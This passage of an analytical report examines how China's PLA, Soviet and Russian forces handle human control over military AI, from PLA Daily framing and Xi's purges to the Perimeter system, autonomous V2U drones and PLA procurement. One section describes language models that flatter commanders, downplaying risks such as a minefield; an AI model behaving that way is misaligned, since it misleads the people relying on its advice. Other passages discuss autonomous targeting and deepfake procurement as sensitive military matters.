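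Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, searched the full text of the articles for Chinese keywords and for phrases that appeared near each other. An article counted if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No human reader or automated classifier sorted the articles, and Lim says his figures measure how often the newspaper uses a certain framing, without interpreting each article closely. The search could count an article that only described an American rule, and it would miss one that placed the decision with a person in unusual words.

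The increase is also smaller than it looks. Articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization (the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces and methods around AI) or unmanned systems rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and the share of them that mentioned the commander's final authority rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the share of those that mentioned it hardly changed. Editors kept repeating the point as the newspaper's coverage of AI grew, but the figures don't show that they became much more insistent.

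Lim found that the articles used operational language about commanders, battlefields and chains of command well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. One article from 2025 argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This emphasis weakens the claim that PLA writers defend human command because the Party requires it. But Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because professional duty and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's authority may be protecting his profession from political interference as well as from algorithms.

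If commanders keep the final decision because AI makes mistakes, their claim to it will weaken as AI improves. The argument that somebody has to answer for the result should last longer, because it would apply even to a perfect machine. But blame may be hard to assign even with a commander in charge. In a 2020 *PLA Daily* article that Metcalf quotes, two writers worried that when a smart weapon went wrong, its designers, producers, managers and users would all share responsibility, making it much harder to hold anyone to account.

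*PLA Daily*'s formulas also leave a good deal of room for machines to act on their own. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes an article in the newspaper that recommended a model in which humans plan and AI executes. A drone that picked its own targets within a commander's plan could fit that model. The article also called for some human oversight, but a person watching a screen would meet that requirement.

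*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) is a useful check on Lim's count because it surveys articles instead of searching for phrases. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, covered all of the about 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 referred to AI in warfare, and 40 discussed its use in military decisions. Many of the writers were as cautious as Lim's figures suggest, and some insisted that people would remain the "supreme rulers of the battlefield" for the foreseeable future.

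Others expected machines to take over in three stages. In the first, a commander asks a language model about similar battles in the past. In the second, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operations from the commander's guidance. In the third, AI runs the process from planning through combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. There was also an argument that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders, but Takagi's examples show that its editors let theorists imagine replacing them, at least in future wars.

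### What an official newspaper can prove

The *PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, and nothing appears in it without authorisation. Its readers are mainly serving soldiers and armed police, and its editors check articles against military and Party positions, according to notes on a translation of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a piece the newspaper published in January 2025. Because the newspaper addresses soldiers first, a claim it repeats over eight years is probably more than propaganda for foreigners. Lim calls the repetition evidence of "institutional commitment", not sincerity.

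A newspaper article still has much less authority than an order. An American official who thinks a weapon needs a senior review can point to Directive 3000.09, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why it does not apply. A Chinese officer could hardly cite an article in the *PLA Daily* as grounds for refusing to launch an autonomous drone, unless an unpublished regulation supported him.

Repeated articles on human command don't prove that units comply. The *PLA Daily* uses terms for false and concealed reporting in 50 to 70 articles a year, which doesn't show that Chinese officers always report truthfully. Some of the articles on human command may likewise be aimed at officers who have begun to accept whatever the software suggests.

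### Doubts about the machines

Chinese specialists have practical reasons for caution that have little to do with the Party. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and war from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to using AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from writers with other affiliations or none listed.

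Many of these writers distrusted the AI of their time. They wrote that it could not tell combatants from civilians, and that neural networks could not explain their recommendations. They also feared adversarial samples, which are inputs an enemy has altered to make a model misread them. An unreliable system might fire on its own side, and soldiers who did not trust it might not use it. Testing would not fully solve this, because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

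They worried particularly about Chinese data. The PLA has little combat data for training its models, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still wrote some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Even data from real battles would be hard to label, because the enemy tries to deceive.

Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are. His search terms also paired AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would naturally turn up people who worry about escalation. He treated recommendations for improvement as signs of present weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but some may only have been proposals for research. All the articles predate the wide use of large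 language models.

Most of the authors still wanted China to develop military AI, and hoped it would help the PLA catch up with or overtake the United States. Bresnick notes that their doubts largely match the Pentagon's.

A newer worry is that language models flatter their users. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that a June 2026 *PLA Daily* article called such AI a "severe threat". Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. If a general who favours one landing beach asks such a model to compare three, it may find reasons to prefer his, play down the minefield there and say little about the other two.

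*Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examines this problem in armed forces generally, not just China's. But it would be especially harmful where a general's staff already agree with him out of fear, because he would lose an independent second opinion. The *PLA Daily* article also described generative AI as rapidly entering command and control, intelligence assessment and war games, and called for better safeguards rather than its removal.

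### A commission of two

The case that Party control invites machines in begins with the purges. Xi started his current term in 2022 with six officers under him on the Central Military Commission, and five have since been purged. The defence ministry announced investigations of the last two on 24 January 2026. Zhang Youxia was the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli ran the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Both had fought in China's border battles with Vietnam. Mint reports that Zhang has been accused of disloyalty and forming factions. In late August both men also lost their seats on the state commission, the government's counterpart to the Party body, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

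That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who has never commanded troops in the field, on the Commission. Lim argued in August that Xi could fill the empty seats at a single meeting of the Central Committee, the Party's wider leadership, and that his failure to do so suggested he was willing to leave them empty. That reading has held up so far. The committee met from 26 to 29 October, and ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports that it confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials and officers but named nobody to the vacant seats. Neither the defence minister nor the military's new discipline chief joined the Commission. Deputies still run the Joint Staff and the Political Work Department, which handles senior appointments, according to *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*, a Japanese report republished by HeadTopics.

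Xi has been more willing to appoint new commanders at lower levels. Generals at the October meeting wore insignia that suggested new leaders for the five theatre commands, according to UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Beijing had not announced the appointments, and some of the officers may be serving only temporarily. About 30 generals have been investigated since 2023, and nine more have disappeared from public view. Although the PLA can evidently fill its commands, it cannot quickly replace the experience it has lost.

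On 30 July, when the Commission had only two members left, Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, reports that he also asked for wider military use of unmanned technology and rigorous testing under combat conditions. The speech is clear evidence that Xi wants more military AI, but not that he wants AI to make decisions that generals make now. He had already called for faster intelligentization in 2017, years before he removed these men, so the purges cannot explain why the programme began.

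### Machines in place of trusted officers

Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul based *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, on PLA purchase requests. By Lim's account, they argued that China's leaders do not fully trust the PLA's chain of command. Those leaders may therefore look to decision-support systems, which sort information and propose options to a commander, to make up for what the three call a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

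Doubts about the officers' ability predate the purges, and the PLA has published them itself. For about a decade its press has complained of the "five incapables", meaning some officers' inability to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. A planning program could plausibly help with most of these. It could compare routes for a colonel who had never moved a brigade, or show him that his fuel would run out on the second day.

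Planning software for that colonel would not solve the problem of disloyalty. Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could seek AI-enabled command to get around their possible disloyalty. Such a system would have to move decisions away from the officers and towards the centre. This would suit the Chairman Responsibility System. Lim writes that under it, operational authority runs through Xi and his personal staff, and that Xi may now regard the Commission as largely ceremonial. A few trusted aides could not read every report from five theatre commands, but AI could summarise the reports for them and draft the replies.

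Lim doubts that AI can replace commanders, partly because the army's own newspaper has rejected the idea for years. He sees a contradiction in the PLA calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while its leader keeps removing them. The contradiction is less sharp than he suggests, because most of the articles he counted defend the commander's authority, which an inexperienced commander can also have. If the young colonel receives three plans from the software every morning and always approves the first, he makes the final decision and bears the responsibility, as the *PLA Daily* requires, but uses almost none of his own judgement. A leader could therefore replace his officers' judgement with software without breaking the rule that a human decides.

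The purchase requests don't establish Xi's motives either, because the Pentagon and other militaries with experienced, trusted officers also buy decision-support software. Stronger evidence would be a rule letting units act on a program's proposal without a commander's approval, or a cut in the number of officers who plan operations, but neither has come to light.

Xi could also wait out the disruption. Joel Wuthnow, whose argument Lim summarises, thinks it is temporary and expects better-qualified commanders by the late 2020s. He worries more that those commanders will have too little standing to contradict Xi when he is overconfident about a war. Software that flatters its user would not solve that problem.

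### What frightened officers report

Purges can also spoil the information that decision-support systems need. China has a precedent for this. In 1958 local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the exaggerations in 1959. Mao purged him, and a campaign against people who shared his doubts made honest reporting even more dangerous. The state kept taking grain that it believed the villages could spare, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

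The same thing could happen in the military with only a few false numbers. Suppose ten missile brigades each have 40 launchers, of which 28 work, for a total of 280 working launchers. Two commanders report 28. The other eight have watched their superiors disappear and report 38, so headquarters sees a total of 360. Its planning software compares an attack that needs 350 launchers with one that needs 250. It recommends the larger attack, which then begins 70 launchers short.

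Headquarters could not fix this by assuming that everyone exaggerates. If it cut each report by about a quarter, the eight false figures would be correct, but the two honest brigades would seem to have only 21 working launchers each. Without the cut, the software still ranks the honest brigades as the weakest and might give the hardest task to one that lied. A general who had known the ten commanders for years might guess which of them to believe. The purges have removed many such generals, and Xi had not inspected any units in 2026, according to the report on HeadTopics.

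False reports do further damage if engineers use them to train AI. When officers script an exercise so that their side wins, the records will show that the scripted tactics work. A model trained on those records will recommend the same tactics against an enemy who isn't following the script. The writers Bresnick cites already worried that exercises were too unlike real combat, and fabricated results would make the problem worse.

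Lim points out that software relying on readiness reports, supply data or personnel files is directly exposed to the danger, while software that tracks submarines from sonar recordings is much less so. The most vulnerable systems are therefore the ones a leader would want in order to make up for weak commanders. A drone's targeting program could work perfectly while the headquarters that launched the drone badly misjudged its own strength.

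The Commission knows that officers fabricate. Its disciplinary regulations of late 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles on AI and its data, rising from nine a year in 2018 to 77 in 2025. One warned that skewed training data could lead a model to waste fire on secondary targets. But he found none pointing out that officers under political pressure might feed false reports to military AI.

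He suggests that PLA specialists either have not seen the connection or cannot publish it, since they would have to blame Xi's own campaign. The second explanation seems much more likely, given how much they write about each half of the problem. Lim adds that an army cannot address a problem it cannot mention in the place where it "thinks aloud". That probably goes too far, because the PLA also has internal publications and reports, where officers can be somewhat franker. It may still be hard to find anyone willing to sign a report on this problem. Martin Hála, a Czech sinologist, said in ČT24's *Si upevňuje moc. Čistky v Číně zasahují i armádní špičky* that the purges have made the Party better at carrying out instructions, but that terror inside it stifles initiative from below.

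Software could catch some of the lies. A brigade exposes a false report when it claims 38 working launchers but orders spare parts for 12 broken ones, and a program can compare such records across the whole army far faster than inspectors can. A leader who distrusts his officers might want AI for this even if he never let it plan a battle. But commanders would soon learn which records the program compared, and some would stop ordering the parts.

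## What Soviet and Russian practice shows about automation under central command

Soviet leaders had to decide how far to trust machines with nuclear weapons decades before PLA theorists began writing about AI commanders. Like the PLA, their armed forces answered to a Communist party that was wary of independent generals. Some designers of the Soviet systems later talked to American researchers, so outsiders know more about those systems than about anything comparable in China. The war in Ukraine has since provided physical evidence, in Russian drones that technicians can take apart.

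### The always/never problem

A ruler who fears a coup would face the always/never problem with armed drones, a concept that comes from the study of nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) recounts that the political scientist Peter Feaver used the term for the conflict between having weapons always fire when leaders order it and never fire otherwise.

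Feaver also distinguished assertive control, which keeps the power to fire with leaders at the top, from delegative control, which passes it down to commanders in the field. Under assertive control, a missile regiment that loses contact with the capital cannot fire, so an enemy could disarm it by killing the leaders. Delegative control would let the regiment's commander fire, but he might do so by mistake if a broken cable made him think war had begun.

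Vipin Narang, another political scientist, finds these categories too rigid. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, he argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability to use its weapons at some point, so the important difference is when. An officer may also have the ability without the authority. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote in an October 1993 newspaper article that the Russian and American militaries both held all the codes they needed to launch a nuclear attack, although most people believed that each needed codes from its president (Blair, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*).

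Armies face a similar choice with ordinary weapons. Western forces officially favour mission command, in which a commander explains the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. A captain told to keep the enemy from crossing a river until evening can blow up the bridge without asking. The Soviet army gave more detailed orders and drilled its junior officers in set procedures. This suited an army of conscripts with few experienced sergeants, and it let a general move several divisions to one timetable. But it depended on orders getting through. When Russian columns stalled in Ukraine in 2022, several generals died near the front, by most accounts partly because they had gone there to sort out the confusion themselves.

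In some ways, an autonomous weapon suits the Soviet tradition better than it suits mission command, even though it acts without asking. A drone that looks for tanks inside a box on a map is following a detailed plan, and it will not depart from that plan because the plan no longer makes sense. A commander who wants his captains to carry out orders exactly might prefer the drone to a captain who improvises.

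### How Perimeter worked

Soviet planners feared that an American surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, collected interviews with former officials, including General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems. He said that satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact and that radar confirmed the attack about 14 minutes before the first missile landed. An order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. That left the leaders somewhat more than ten minutes to decide.

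The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) expresses less confidence in the warning system. It argues that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could not really count on detecting an attack with two independent kinds of sensor, and so had to design its command system differently. If the leaders waited until bombs fell, they might have little left to fire. Aleksei Kalashnikov, another former official, calculated that only 2% of Soviet missiles could launch after a full American attack, though a military research institute put the figure at 10%.

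The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in English. Blair's account relies on Russians who designed and operated it, and on American officials who confirmed key details. He explains the system through a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart.

The General Staff began the test by sending a message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that stopped lower ranks from launching missiles on their own, and it allowed the station to operate without further orders. In a war, the station's instruments would then check for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby. If they detected both, the station would assemble a launch order with the codes and send it through a buried antenna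 to sites up to 600 miles away.

Special rockets at those sites carried radio transmitters. They would record the order, launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the command to fire. The nuclear missiles below would launch without help from their local crews. In the 1984 test, a radio rocket from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

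### Whether a person had to decide

Blair wrote that once the General Staff had turned Perimeter on, a small team had to carry out some mechanical steps and machines did the rest. Other witnesses disagree about how much the people in the bunker could decide.

Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that the system would launch every surviving missile even if every leader was dead, without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had helped run the main Soviet missile research institute, gave Hines and colleagues almost the opposite account. He said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, with sensors for light, radiation and seismic shock, and that two senior officials had approved it. But Korobushin then persuaded Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, to reject it, Surikov said, and the trigger "was never realized."

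A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but found them too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, contrast his statement with those of several other interviewees, who said that the trigger was in service but commanders would activate it only in a crisis. They also note that two Western specialists, Steven Zaloga and Blair, believe the automatic version became operational.

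David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a version that relied on duty officers. In the passage quoted by Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, a "higher authority" that feared an attack would give permission in advance, and the officers would hurry to hardened concrete globes deep underground. According to a 2009 account on Daily Kos, three or four officers would check that the switch was on, that they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the military commanders, and that seismic and other instruments had detected nuclear strikes. If so, they could launch the radio rockets. According to the same account, Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers but decided it was too risky to leave the decision to computers.

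These accounts may be more compatible than they seem. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so he could have rejected the fully automatic trigger at about the time his staff was testing a crewed version. If so, Korobushin may have been describing the crewed version loosely. He had a motive to exaggerate, because he brought up the system to argue that American plans to kill the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Surikov had less reason to invent the rejection of his own design. But Hines's records of both conversations are based on notes, not recordings, and neither man produced a document.

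Even if the officers were there, it is uncertain how free they were to decide. An officer with a checklist adds little human judgement if he has orders to launch whenever all three answers are yes. He makes a difference only if he can notice that something is wrong and is willing to act on it. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning centre, reported an alarm as false although his computer showed five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. But Petrov's job was to report to his superiors, and a Perimeter crew would have lost contact with theirs.

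### A switch in the General Staff's hands

The main protection against an accident was that the system was normally off. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin answered that commanders would activate it only during a crisis. The rest of the Soviet command system also leaned towards preventing a launch over ensuring one. Korobushin said that if a conventional attack threatened to overrun Soviet missile silos, standing procedure was to blow up the missiles rather than fire them.

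Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to launch too early. The WarfareSims blog post *Perimeter, again* quotes a magazine article in which Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two Russians familiar with the system, said its purpose was to restrain impatient Soviet leaders. If radar showed missiles ten minutes away, leaders without Perimeter would have to fire at once or risk losing the chance. Perimeter let them switch it on and wait. It would launch nothing if the alarm was false, because no bombs would explode, but would retaliate after their deaths if the attack was real.

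The Soviet government's secrecy about Perimeter supports this explanation, because a secret weapon could not have frightened Washington. But Yarynich had worked on the system and would naturally have wanted to see it as a safeguard. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to measure but clearly rose in a nuclear crisis, which is when the General Staff would have turned the system on.

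The United States dealt with the same danger mainly by delegating to people. Blair wrote that American commanders had long had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions nearly match those on the Perimeter checklist. The practice dated back to the 1950s. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* draws on President Eisenhower's instructions to argue that defenders against cyberattacks may also need advance permission to act.

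The United States trusted its generals with a decision that the Soviet Union gave to a small team and a great deal of machinery. This gives some support to Horowitz's argument that autocrats may prefer machines to officers, especially since Perimeter would have bypassed commanders in the field. But it is only one comparison, and relying on a few generals was not obviously safer, because a general who had lost contact with Washington could also misread the situation.

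Perimeter apparently still exists. According to Russian Defense Policy, General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was working and that engineers had improved it. He said it could launch only what survived an American first strike. He did not explain the improvements, so it is unknown whether they changed the crew's role. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a crew following a checklist might satisfy that wording.

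### Why jamming favours autonomy

In Ukraine, Russian forces have been much readier to let a weapon act without its operator. Both armies jam radio signals heavily, and a remotely piloted drone is most vulnerable to jamming as it nears its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If an operator is 10 kilometres from his target and a jammer beside the target transmits with the same power, the drone receives both signals equally strongly at the halfway point. With 200 metres to go, it is 49 times as far from the operator as from the jammer, and the jamming is about 2,400 times as strong as the operator's signal. Hills and better antennas change the numbers, but drones often lose their link in the last seconds of flight.

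One remedy is software that tracks a target the operator has chosen and steers the drone into it after the link fails. More advanced software also searches for the target. Both armies also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. But the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees.

### What technicians found inside the drones

The Russian Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. It has the more modest kind of autonomy. Technicians have found Nvidia computers inside recovered Lancets, and some strike videos show a box locking on to a vehicle. As far as outsiders can tell, an operator usually found and chose the vehicle first.

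The V2U seems to go further. Ukraine's military intelligence service says the drone's key feature is that it can search for and select targets with AI, as Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Inside it, the service found a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia processor, and only one satellite navigation module. The drone navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. This design makes sense because jamming can block both satellite signals and the operator's link.

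Russia first used the V2U in combat in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who had inspected recovered examples, estimated that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, as reported in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). He also thought the flights were helping to train the drone's AI.

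The strongest claim about the V2U drone comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon. It cites Ukrainian examinations that found none of the communication parts an operator would need, and reports that V2Us chose targets independently and used painted markings to coordinate in groups. It also says that Russia kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

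UNITED24 Media, by contrast, reports that an operator can take control of a V2U through a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Long War Journal shows that Russia changed the design over time, and technicians may have opened different versions. Even with a SIM card, the operator may let the software choose targets, and cannot intervene where there is no mobile signal.

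Hardware is also a poor guide to how well the software recognises objects. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that tanks and howitzers look unlike almost anything else near the front, so a well-trained model could detect them. But both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. It would be very hard for a drone to tell a van full of soldiers from one full of farm workers unless it saw people in uniform get in.

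Other recovered drones offer weaker evidence of the same thing. A Molniya, one of Russia's cheap strike drones, hit a Ukrainian facility and was found to have a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna, according to TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*. An upgraded Iranian-designed Shahed drone carried another Nvidia computer, which Ukrainian specialists believe could help it recognise targets under jamming (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*). Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have good reason to draw attention to Western chips in Russian weapons.

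The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* is more sceptical about both armies. It says drones with machine learning still generally need an operator to identify a target, retrain the model for new surroundings and maintain some communication with the drone. This probably still describes most drones in the war, but it doesn't rule out a smaller number that search on their own, and CSIS claims no more than that for the V2U.

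### What Moscow has published

Russia's defence ministry has published very little about when weapons that use AI may fire. It adopted a concept for these weapons in 2022, and Russia, which opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons, circulated the concept in UN talks the following year. The concept supports human control in general terms, but a drone unit could not tell from it whether it may launch a V2U into an area where civilians are driving.

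The Kremlin has been more specific about what it wants to build. CSIS reports that in April 2025 President Putin called for domestic, "protected" AI in the military's automated command systems. He later said defence and the security services must rely only on Russian AI. In February 2026 he set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB. The state's ten-year weapons plan is classified.

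A draft AI law that the Russian government put forward in March 2026 exempts defence and security. CSIS describes the result as strict civilian oversight alongside "unconstrained" military development, but the exemption alone does not show that military development is unconstrained. European law exempts armies too, and Russian commanders may have orders that the public cannot see. Still, no published Russian rule would have stopped a unit from using the V2U as CSIS describes.

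Russia also does not yet have the sovereign technology Putin wants. Russian developers build on Western open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral, and on Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in recovered Russian systems and found that US-based companies accounted for 57% of the processors. Russian forces evidently need the drones enough to accept this dependence, even though a ruler who fears hidden faults in foreign technology would prefer to avoid it.

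### Tight control over missiles, loose control over drones

Central command has controlled some weapons more tightly than others. Perimeter and the V2U both let machines act after a link has failed. But Perimeter could do nothing until the General Staff had unlocked it and nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, while a unit can decide on its own to launch a V2U the same morning.

The consequences of a mistake explain much of the difference. If a V2U attacks the wrong thing, Russia loses one cheap drone and may kill civilians whom its commanders appear to regard as an acceptable loss, while one mistaken launch order from Perimeter could have destroyed the Soviet Union. There is also less time to wait for a person's decision with a drone, because a jammed drone is useless within seconds, while the Soviet leaders would have had at least some minutes.

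Russia has also controlled weapons development less tightly than its reputation suggests. Kronshtadt Group, one of the country's flagship drone companies, promised large aircraft with sophisticated AI, and CSIS treats it as a warning about ambitious plans that never reached the battlefield in quantity. Civilian engineers and volunteers started the Molniya drone in something close to a garage, and the state paid for mass production once it had proved itself in combat. A government that likes central direction can evidently accept a weapon it did not plan, as long as the people who build and use it are fighting the same enemy.

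China could follow the same pattern, keeping people firmly in charge of nuclear launch and headquarters while cheap drones act alone where jamming is heavy. That would match Chen's report that the PLA was giving front-line machines more autonomy and keeping command authority with people. But Russia loosened control during a long war in which it was losing drones every day. The PLA has been preparing in peacetime, so it has had more time to test weapons and less reason to accept unreliable ones.

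Ukraine, a democracy, moved in the same direction under the same pressure. Its developers have built software that steers a drone through the last few hundred metres after the operator has marked a target and lost the connection. In 2023 the makers of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, said it had already attacked vehicles without an operator on a small scale. Ukraine's parliament, independent newspapers and Western allies, who care how it fights, did not stop this work. Its army does have one strong reason for care that the Russian army lacks, because most of the civilians near its targets are Ukrainians.

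## What rival forces and intelligence services are known to be using

Ukrainian technicians can take apart crashed Russian drones, but nobody outside China has been able to inspect a PLA command system that way. Without that access, the best evidence is the PLA's purchase requests and, for intelligence services, the operations that defenders have detected.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

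Probasco and colleagues found their 9,000 purchase requests by searching a larger set of PLA documents for keywords and using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to pick out the ones that concerned AI. The model also translated them, and the researchers read a large subset and consulted the Chinese originals. They used a broad definition of AI that included chips, drones and data labelling, so 9,000 is not a count of AI systems. They did not count requests by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study cannot show how much the PLA as a whole wants any one kind of tool.

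PLA units sought software for commanders that would read news, social media and business data and predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. They also requested help planning responses to "major international and domestic events" and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Nobody can steer 80 drones individually, so such a system would have to leave most of the flying to software, even if a person still ordered every attack.

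American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. Hardly any concerned the choice of weapon or the attack itself, where human approval matters most. But the researchers set aside most requests for drones and robots for a later study, and armies seldom advertise publicly for the software that fires their main weapons, so the scarcity of such requests is weak evidence that the PLA reserves those steps for people. Some requests did concern weapons after launch, such as torpedoes that home in on submarines and missiles that must tell a target from its background.

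Readers can also misread the Chinese word for "target", which appears in the ordinary technical term for object detection. That term covers both programs that spot a satellite and programs that aim at one. Probasco and colleagues warn that some of the space requests may have been for observation only.

Requests for intelligence work were more varied. PLA units wanted to translate Ukrainian documents, recognise the voices of key leaders in recordings and produce weekly reports automatically. One asked for a library of fake images, sound and video, with source material in at least ten languages, that would let operators replace people's faces in real footage. Another wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Others asked for tools to scan the online activity of thousands of people, search their payment records for gambling, or detect software that gets round China's internet controls.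 The researchers often could not tell whether the people under surveillance would be soldiers or civilians.

The American military has also sought deepfakes. In 2024 The Intercept reported on a procurement document in which US special operations forces asked for technology to create convincing fake internet users. The PLA's request for Tibet is more unusual because it was apparently for use on China's own population.

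The cyber requests covered both attack and defence. One was for a platform that would hunt for intruders, lure them with decoy systems and trace them to their origin. Another was for AI to test several encryption methods, probably including one that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

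### Accuracy figures but no rules on approval

Some requests set precise reliability standards. One or more buyers wanted cameras that had an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and could identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. At 97%, a camera would still get 30 people in every 1,000 wrong, which matters little at a gate where a guard can check passes. The study includes no comparable figure for how often a targeting program may mistake a civilian ship for a warship.

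It also has no example of a request that includes rules on who must approve an attack. One unit wanted network traffic displayed so that human operators could make better decisions, and another wanted software that would automatically act against a newly discovered vulnerability. Neither request involves lethal force. The lack of approval rules is weak evidence either way, because a purchase request describes a product, and a unit's orders normally govern when to use it. For example, a Pentagon request for image-recognition software would have little need to repeat Directive 3000.09.

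Many of these small projects had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the buyers were experimenting and expected some to fail. At least one unit asked for software that could track 350 vehicles at once. The winning company's program might track 350 in a demonstration but only 40 in heavy rain, and Probasco and colleagues had no test results that would reveal such a shortfall.

The requests may also make the newcomers that the PLA hoped to attract look more important than they are. Eleven of the top fifteen organisations in CSET's companion set of contract awards were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. Those organisations also do classified work, which neither set includes.

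### A military chatbot built on Llama

ChatBIT is the first well-known case of a PLA institution adapting a commercial language model. Six Chinese researchers described it in June 2024 as a chatbot meant to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, according to a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2024). They built ChatBIT from Llama 2 13B, an early open-weight model from the American company Meta. They claimed that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Nobody has shown that a PLA unit used ChatBIT.

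Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that such terms are hard to enforce once anyone can modify a model. Mobile World Live reported that Meta rejected the allegation about its model's military role. A few days later, Meta made an exception to its terms for American defence agencies and their contractors. The PLA still had no permission to use Llama, but it could run the model anyway, because a supplier's terms for an open-weight model restrain only the users who choose to follow them.

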